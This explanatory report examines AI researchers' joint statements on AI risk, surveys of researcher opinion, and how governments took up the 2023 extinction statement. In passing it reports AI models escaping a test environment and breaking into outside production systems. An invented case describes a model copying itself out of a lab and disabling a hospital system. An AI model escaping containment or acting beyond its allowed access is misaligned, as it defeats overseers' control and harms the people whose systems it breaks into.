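# Researchers' joint statements on AI risk and what governments did with them

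## The statements, the official assessments and what counts as uptake

Joint statements on AI risk are short public texts in which artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, usually alongside other public figures, warn about the dangers of advanced AI systems. Most also ask governments to act. The current series began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, according to The Decoder. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing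 Award, the highest honour in computer science. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Their companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Later statements made more specific requests. Some called for red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that an agreement would prohibit any developer or state from pursuing. Another called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. During the same years, governments held AI summits, commissioned scientific reviews, passed some laws and founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks.

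Governments acted after the researchers' warnings, but the sequence alone does not show that the warnings were the reason. Whether a government did what a statement asked is a separate question from whether it did so because of the statement. A government can grant a request for reasons of its own, or take a warning seriously and then do something quite different from what the signatories wanted.

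### Which texts count

A researcher statement is a text that researchers sign or endorse in their own names, outside any official mandate to assess evidence. The letter of October 2026 closely fits this definition. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) lists 420 signatories, mostly university academics, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they come from 34 countries. According to David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto quoted in Nichols' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), the scientists drafted the letter themselves after talking with people in both AI and computer security.

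Most of the other lists are more mixed. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which includes Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. These signatures are not government responses, since officials who sign an open letter commit only themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the organisation verified each signature by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

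Who signs a statement seems to depend on what it calls for. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares three of them. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the pause letter of March 2023, but Elon Musk is the only company leader the explainer names among its signatories. The extinction statement called for no restrictions, and several heads of leading labs signed it. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition, and no head of an AI company signed it in its first days. The pattern matters for governments, though the sample is small, because the statements with the broadest backing have tended to call for the least.

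*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, is a borderline case of a researchers' statement. It asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. A copy of the launch list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the signatories, whose job titles range from chief scientist to recruiter and account executive. The statement qualifies because hundreds of the named signatories are research staff, but the total includes many people who are not scientists. Two other texts do not qualify. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter defending openly released models that Microsoft organised the same month, but its 235 signatories were companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*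 (2026) gives most prominence to endorsements from trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations, which makes it more a coalition platform than a researchers' text.

A formal assessment is a review of the evidence that governments or the United Nations commission, with appointed authors and a set procedure. A government-hosted consensus falls between a researcher statement and a formal assessment. It is a text that researchers agree on at a meeting convened by a government. Singapore brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments on 26 April 2025, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed on 8 May. According to the hosts' account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, participants came from 11 countries.

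The Singapore Consensus has features of both a researcher statement and a formal assessment. Like a researcher statement, it has named individuals behind it: Bengio (2025) and 87 co-authors released the full version that June. Like a formal assessment, it has a government sponsor and covers technical matters at length. But no group of states gave its authors a mandate to review the evidence on AI risk. The Singapore Conference on AI presents it as a conference outcome document that builds on an existing formal assessment and remains open to revision. Because Singapore's government arranged the text, a citation by its own officials is weaker evidence of influence than a citation by a government that had no part in the meeting.

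The table below lists the main texts. Its signatory counts depend on the date and on who is included. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories for the extinction statement at launch. For the Statement on Superintelligence, Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports more than 850 public figures, whereas the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, now shows 134,015 signatures. The larger figure measures public support and is weak evidence of expert opinion. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August.

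Some of the smaller texts came out of meetings. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers a later round in Shanghai. The Manhattan Declaration of September 2024 had only 21 signatories, some of whom had just served on a UN advisory body, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. Figures for the red lines call come from The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and those for a warning about the economy come from the law firm CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026).

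| Date | Text and organiser | Signatories | Request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | Researchers including Bengio and Russell; Elon Musk | Six-month pause on advanced AI research | The Decoder |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk (Center for AI Safety) | 350+ executives, researchers and engineers | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Roose |
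| 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety (with CHAI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation) | Chinese and Western AI scientists | Joint strategy on AI risk | CHAI |
| Sep 2024 | Manhattan Declaration | 21 researchers and policy specialists | Ten steps towards shared scientific understanding | GZERO Media |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus (Singapore; government-hosted) | 100+ participants from research, industry and government | Agreed priorities for safety research | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
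| Jul 2025 | Shanghai dialogue (Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) | Chinese and international AI scientists, including Hinton | Cooperation to keep AI controllable | IDAIS |
| Sep 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | 200+, including 10 Nobel laureates, politicians and lab scientists | Red lines by the end of 2026 | The Star |
| Oct 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | 850+ public figures; later 134,015 signatures in all | Ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Future of Life Institute |
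| Jul 2026 | We Must Act Now | 200+ economists, AI researchers and executives | Prepare for economic upheaval | CMS |
| Jul 2026 | Pacing the Frontier (backed by nonprofits) | 1,134 staff of AI companies at launch | US support for tools to pace AI development | SiliconANGLE |
| Oct 2026 | Letter on AI and cybersecurity (the scientists themselves) | 420 scientists | Isolate risky models; found an international body; report failures | *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* |

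### The two formal assessments

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, mandated the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February 2026. Bengio chairs the report and a team of more than 30 people writes it, with a secretariat from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to adopt and have full discretion over the content. In return, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the nominated experts give only technical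 feedback. The second edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI, including cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and was created by a more political body. Member states agreed to create it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and the UN General Assembly adopted its founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the panel presents this report to a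 new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and gives updates up to twice a year. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and, according to CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*, do so in a personal capacity. The Inquirer reported that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The panel's mandate is global, but the Trump administration, whose country is home to most frontier AI companies, objected to what it considered a nontransparent selection and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies.

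Neither body is allowed to tell governments which law to pass. Researchers' statements are written largely to do that, so an assessment that stops short of a statement's demand has not necessarily rejected it. It is more useful to compare their factual claims. A statement leads when it makes a claim before formal assessments do, and lags when it repeats what they have already found.

Many of the people who signed the statements also contributed to the official assessments, so agreement between a statement and an assessment is not independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and signed the extinction statement, the Statement on Superintelligence and the October 2026 letter. Hinton and Russell are senior advisers to the report and frequent signatories. James Manyika of Google signed the extinction statement and the Manhattan Declaration, sat on the UN's earlier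 advisory body and informally reviewed the 2026 report. An assessment mostly adds procedure: citations, outside review, and colleagues who can object before publication.

### A scale for uptake

Uptake is any recorded use of a statement by a government. It ranges from a passing mention to a law, and five steps cover the range:

- No recorded response. No official speech, transcript or document refers to the statement, and no official act matches its request.
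- Acknowledged. An official shows awareness of the statement, for instance by answering a question about it or meeting its signatories, without making use of its content.
- Quoted or cited in an official text. A published speech, summit declaration, strategy or bill repeats the statement's words or names it as a source.
- Request adopted as a commitment. A government promises, alone or with others, to do what the statement asked. A promise without legal force is enough.
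- Institution, funding or binding rule that matches the request.

The steps describe what governments did, regardless of motive, so a government can reach the last step without mentioning the statement. An unpassed bill is its sponsors' proposal. It can count as an official text that quotes a statement, but it becomes a binding rule only when enacted.

Matching government actions to a statement's requests requires comparing them item by item. The October 2026 letter makes three recommendations: isolate AI models capable of cyberattacks, create an international body to set standards and track failures, and report to that body, with eventual publication, every security incident involving a containment failure (when a model under test reaches systems outside its test environment). A government that imposed incident reporting at home and ignored the rest would have met part of one recommendation.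 Vague requests are easier to match, so a match proves less. Almost any safety measure could pass for treating extinction risk as "a global priority", and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* careful and slightly vague.

Open rejection should be recorded separately, because a minister may quote a warning with approval but refuse the measure its signatories want, and a single position on the scale would not show both. A rejection counts only if a government addresses the statement or its specific request, so adopting a contrary policy is not enough.

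### Tests for attribution

Attribution means judging how far an official act was due to a statement rather than to something else. The first step is to check the order of events, which rules out some apparent responses. Press reports on the October 2026 letter mention two official positions. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated an international board with powers over testing and incident reporting, according to Nichols. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Both spoke before the letter came out, so neither was responding to it.

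A government action that meets the timing test still needs evidence linking it to the statement. The best evidence commonly available is an official naming the statement as a reason, but this is imperfect because politicians like to cite eminent scientists in support of decisions they have already made. Silence is only weak evidence against a link, since politicians have little incentive to credit a petition for an idea they would rather call their own.

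The dates on consultation papers, budget lines and negotiating drafts can then show whether the policy was already under way before the statement. If an earlier draft contains the measure, the statement can at most have sped it up, altered it or helped keep it from being dropped.

The last test is whether an incident, lobbying or public opinion could explain the act. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An event like that can prompt both a letter and a government measure, which makes the letter look like the cause of the measure. Public opinion can also prompt both. The Center for AI Safety's own press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, so politicians had a worried public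 to respond to before the statement appeared. Some signatories also run companies that can lobby a ministry directly, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the signature or the lobbying influenced the government.

### Four routes into policy

A statement could put a subject on the agenda, help officials justify a decision, supply wording, or bring its signatories into government as advisers. Each effect would leave different evidence.

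The extinction statement's declared aim was agenda-setting. Its hosts wanted to "open up discussion" of severe risks that experts found hard to voice. If it worked, those risks should appear in speeches, hearings and summit programmes that had previously left them out, quite possibly without quoting the statement. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of this process. In his model, problems, proposals and politics run as three largely separate streams. When they meet, often after a crisis or a change of government, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready can push it through. On this view, a letter's effect depends heavily on its timing, and a good proposal may wait for years.

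A joint statement can give political cover to officials who already favour a measure and need protection from the charge of alarmism. The evidence for this is a plan that predates the statement, together with a public defence that relies on the signatories' standing. A statement can also influence the wording of official texts. This is the easiest influence to detect, because a distinctive phrase, such as the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, reappears. It may also be the shallowest, since a government can borrow a sentence without changing its policy.

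Governments keep records of the advisers they appoint. Peter Haas, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that governments facing technical uncertainty turn to "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In his account, these networks gain influence as their members take up official positions. Bengio fits this pattern. He signed two warnings in the spring of 2023 and later chaired the assessment that governments launched that November. But he was already among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and governments might well have picked him even if he had signed nothing.

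AI researchers may not form such a community. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter and attributes the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. The letter presents the incidents both as possible evidence for alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) and as lapses in ordinary security practice. Experts who disagree about causes can sometimes still agree on a remedy, but Haas's theory also requires them to share beliefs about causes.

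### An invented case

Suppose 300 AI researchers publish a letter on 1 March asking governments to make companies report, within 24 hours, any case in which a model copies itself to an outside computer, and to publish the reports. Ten days later, one country's technology minister tells parliament that she has read the letter, which counts as acknowledgement. In May her ministry quotes a sentence from it in a strategy, which counts as the third step. At a summit in July the country promises to set up a reporting scheme, which counts as a commitment. The following February its parliament passes a law requiring companies to report such cases within 15 days, in confidence. This is a binding rule but only a partial match, because the deadline is far longer than the letter requested and the reports will not be published. Meanwhile, a minister in a neighbouring country calls the letter alarmist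 and refuses the request. This is recorded as open rejection, and it stays on the record even if that country later passes a similar law.

It is harder to establish how much the letter influenced the law. The law came after the letter, and the minister cited the letter in the final debate. But her ministry had opened a consultation on AI incident reporting the previous November, and in June a model copied itself out of a company's laboratory and disabled a hospital's booking system. The consultation paper covered crashes and data leaks but not self-copying. The May strategy added self-copying, using the letter's wording, a month before the hospital incident.

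So the letter probably does not explain why the country has a reporting law, which was coming anyway, and the incident better explains why the law passed quickly. But the letter is a strong explanation for the clause on self-copying. If the strategy had appeared in July instead of May, the incident could have explained that clause too, and only the borrowed wording could be credited to the researchers.

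## Surveys and experiments on whether researchers agree and whether their agreement changes minds

Surveys are a better way to find out whether AI researchers agree than joint statements, which can look like a scientific consensus when many eminent people sign them. Experiments are the best way to find out whether researchers' warnings change anyone's mind. The surveys are large but often measure different things. The experiments are few, and they mostly study members of the public rather than lawmakers.

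### What a list of signatures leaves out

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of the researchers who read a statement signed it. The pause letter of March 2023 gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), but nobody recorded how many researchers read it and declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute had also personally contacted hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures before publication, so the early names partly reflect whom the institute approached.

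People who choose to take part can also differ greatly from those who do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Attendees answered a question, adapted from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers in 2023. Differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress, may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

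A signature also shows little about why someone signed. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

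They signed anyway because they wanted to slow a commercial race, alert the public, help cautious companies justify their caution or push regulators to act. Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. None thought that the free market alone could be trusted with AI. On this evidence, many of the letter's signatories were not predicting catastrophe, and regulation without a pause would have given many of them what they wanted.

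The study was a course paper with a small sample that overrepresented MIT, and it covered only people who signed. There seems to be no comparable study of researchers who did not sign. This gap matters because those researchers may have seen no danger, disliked the remedy, distrusted the organisers or never opened the email.

### What researchers say when someone asks all of them

The 5 percent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each person $50 to take part. The survey ran in October 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Respondents estimated the probabilities of various outcomes, including extinction.

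O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a much smaller group whether they agreed or disagreed with nine statements about AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

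| Survey | Date | Sample | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Fielded Oct 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Fielded Jun–Jul 2024 | 4,260 authors of online preprints | 7.6% started it; about 4% analysed | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
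| Field | Published Feb 2025 | 111 AI professionals and graduate students | 10% | Agreement with statements about AI risk | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say such risks are overstated |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published Jun 2026 | 272 international experts | Recruited panel | Probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

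Researchers come closest to agreement on mild propositions. In the AI Impacts survey, 70 percent thought society should give safety research higher priority. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's wish for more regulation. Field's results suggest that researchers who agree on even a mild proposition may still disagree about the risks. In Field's sample, 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth held both views. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

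Researchers do not agree on whether to slow AI development, the subject of the pause letter. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. The question did not mention a pause, so it is an imperfect test of support for the letter. Still, a government that declined to slow AI development in 2023 was not defying a consensus among researchers. A decision to spend nothing on safety research would have been harder to defend.

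The extinction statement, which contained no estimate of the risk, lies somewhere between the two. About 58 percent of the AI Impacts respondents put at least a 5 percent chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes (the survey's example was human extinction). Someone who believes that could easily endorse the statement. But none of these surveys included a question on whether extinction risk should rank with pandemics and nuclear war, so we can only infer how much of the field would have signed.

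### How 3 percent and 38 percent can both be right

The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In the other, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks AI will probably do more good than harm. She also sees a 10 percent chance that it eventually causes human extinction, but she worries most about disinformation because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, she counts among the 38 percent. In the UCL survey, she counts under misinformation rather than existential risk, and among the 87 percent who think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Both results describe her correctly, but newspapers could use them to draw opposite conclusions about whether she fears extinction.

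Karanam, a member of the UCL team, comes close to the second reading in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey supports only the narrower claim that few researchers put that threat first. The count also depends on how the team sorted the replies, because it had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to existential risk would bring the total to about 10 percent at most, since a single reply could fall into more than one category. That is close to the 10.6 percent for malicious use, the most common worry.

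Non-response could distort both figures, but probably not enough to explain the gap between them. About 15 percent of the people AI Impacts reached took its survey. If the other 85 percent were only half as likely to give extremely bad outcomes a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone contacted would be about 22 percent instead of 38. The UCL team analysed replies from about 4 percent of the people it invited. If everyone else were twice as likely to name existential risk, the share would rise from 3 percent to just under 7. Even after both large corrections, the first figure would be about three times the second, and the difference in the questions is the natural explanation for the remaining gap.

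In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as the whole sample, 5 percent.

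People working in industry were 61 percent as likely as average to reply to the survey, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. The survey therefore under-represents the kinds of researchers who build frontier systems or whose names appear at the top of open letters. It is somewhat reassuring that industry and academic respondents gave the same median answer.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts gave three versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10 percent that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording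 about control also produced the survey's highest figure, the 51 percent of researchers who gave the outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, suggests that the effect can be far larger. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that it would expect someone whose real estimate is a tiny fraction of a percent to write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, and it makes a median of 5 percent hard to dismiss as a rounding error, but the figure is still imprecise. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and concedes that some respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. A minister could reasonably conclude that many AI researchers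 take the possibility seriously, but should not use the 5 percent in a cost-benefit calculation.

### What has changed since 2023

It is hard to say whether researchers have become more worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, while answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. But respondents also moved up the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, from 2060 to 2047.

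AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, still uses the 2023 survey to compare the answers of 241 AI models with those of human researchers. People who cite AI researchers' views on extinction today are probably citing opinions that are three years old.

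In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. 77 percent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a study published in 2025. The largest group, at 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, and 21 percent were simply positive.

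The 2026 Delphi panel sounds much more alarmed, but its definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Its results are evidence of concern about large near-term harms, including weapons, cyberattacks and false information, but they do not show that researchers have become more likely to agree with the extinction statement.

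### Whether the signatories speak for the field

Yann LeCun is the best-known eminent researcher who rejects the warnings. Field records that LeCun puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99 percent. Signatories therefore cannot claim that researchers are unanimous. *Visions, values, voices*, the UCL team's 2025 report on its survey, says more broadly that researchers "do not speak with one voice". O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and crowd out this variety of views.

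Defenders of the statements can accept most of this. A warning can be right without majority support, and the signatories of the extinction statement did not present themselves as a representative sample. Grace adds that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys show that this assumption is false, even if the individual forecasts are unreliable. The typical estimate in the AI Impacts survey is numerically much closer to LeCun's than to Yampolskiy's, but a 5 percent chance of a permanent catastrophe would justify a much stronger response than a zero percent chance.

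A deeper disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Many of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas from safety research. Some 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas, which Field thinks suggests that better explanation might change minds.

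The causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the arguments persuasive are more likely to study them. The safety researchers Field surveyed also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. O'Donovan and colleagues, drawing on the sociology of technology, expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. A government choosing advisers on extinction risk therefore has to decide whether to treat years spent thinking about the risk as expertise or as a sign of prior conviction, which a survey cannot settle.

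Company heads raise a separate problem because they have money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial interest. Executives could attract investors by talking about AI's enormous future power, and may hope to avoid regulation by sounding responsible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms. But it explains the investment boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush of development then raised concern about existential risk.

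There is also some evidence that commercial interest pushes opinion the other way. In the UCL survey, researchers employed by firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This suggests that working for an AI company is not enough to make someone warn about AI. Executives have different incentives from their staff, however, so the finding does not rule out commercial motives among them. An executive's signature is probably best judged by what it commits the signer to. Signing the extinction statement committed the lab heads to nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept regulation, although their concern about the risk may be sincere. The objection about commercial motives applies much less to university researchers without company ties.

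### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then reported their concerns.

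Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but did not reduce their concern about current harms. Participants in every condition worried more about current harms than about catastrophic risks. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

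With samples of this size, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect, so the result is good evidence against the simple version of the critics' argument. It is weaker evidence about the joint statements, because the experiments tested headlines about catastrophe and did not isolate the effect of adding scientists' names. They also measured concern shortly after exposure, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

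Concern may not lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They say public concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline can make people more worried about extinction without making them write to their representatives.

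The Harvard event was a small test of live persuasion. Among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent during the event. No attendee who claimed expertise in AI gave a higher estimate afterwards. The event had no control group and the audience was already worried, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. If anything, it suggests that such arguments persuade interested laypeople more easily than experts.

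### Why public samples say little about governments

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that measures the effect of showing legislators or ministers a statement on AI risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) comes closest to the right population. It surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, though they have little power over frontier AI companies. According to the paper, studies of political elites are relatively rare. The two surveys can show whether officials' opinions changed, but they cannot isolate the influence of a letter, because ChatGPT and the reaction to it arrived over roughly the same period.

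Polls reviewed in the same paper show that most Americans already favour regulating AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares 120 AI experts with 400 registered US voters on 18 risk scenarios. The later review of such surveys reports that both groups supported regulation, and that the public considered large-scale risks more likely and more damaging than experts did. Politicians who were waiting only for public support could therefore have acted already. A researchers' statement that made voters slightly more anxious would add little to that support unless it also made AI matter more to how they vote.

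Officials also encounter a statement under different conditions from survey participants, who read a headline and tick a box without consequences. A minister hears from companies, civil servants and foreign governments as well as scientists, and any new rule will cost somebody money. The same warning could have no effect on a minister who has already chosen a policy and a large effect on one who is looking for a reason to act.

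The distraction argument is also more plausible for institutions than for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether official agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a ministry with ten staff working on AI has to decide how many will test frontier models and how many will investigate employers. If the extinction statement shifted that balance, the evidence would be in staffing plans and budgets, not in opinion surveys.

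## Speeches and summit texts that quote the 2023 extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full in a major speech in September 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did the same in October. A week after Sunak's speech, governments at Bletchley Park agreed a declaration that did not include the statement, and later summit texts moved further from its language. Britain set up institutions that fit the statement's broad request, but it had announced the first funding for that work before the statement appeared.

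### How officials used the sentence

The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree on it. The sentence names no government, measure or deadline, so politicians could repeat it without committing to anything specific.

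The word "extinction" is the best sign that an official text is drawing on the 2023 statement. A comparison with nuclear war is less reliable, because officials were already making similar ones. On the day the statement came out, MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, recalled that Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, had compared AI with nuclear weapons a month earlier. She called AI technologies perhaps the most powerful weapons of this century.

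Sunak quickly shared the statement on Twitter, writing, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He also told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He did not say whether he agreed with the signatories. He spoke of agreeing "guardrails" with companies and other countries, which left his existing policy in place. A white paper in March had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. The day after the statement came out, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as "keenly light touch".

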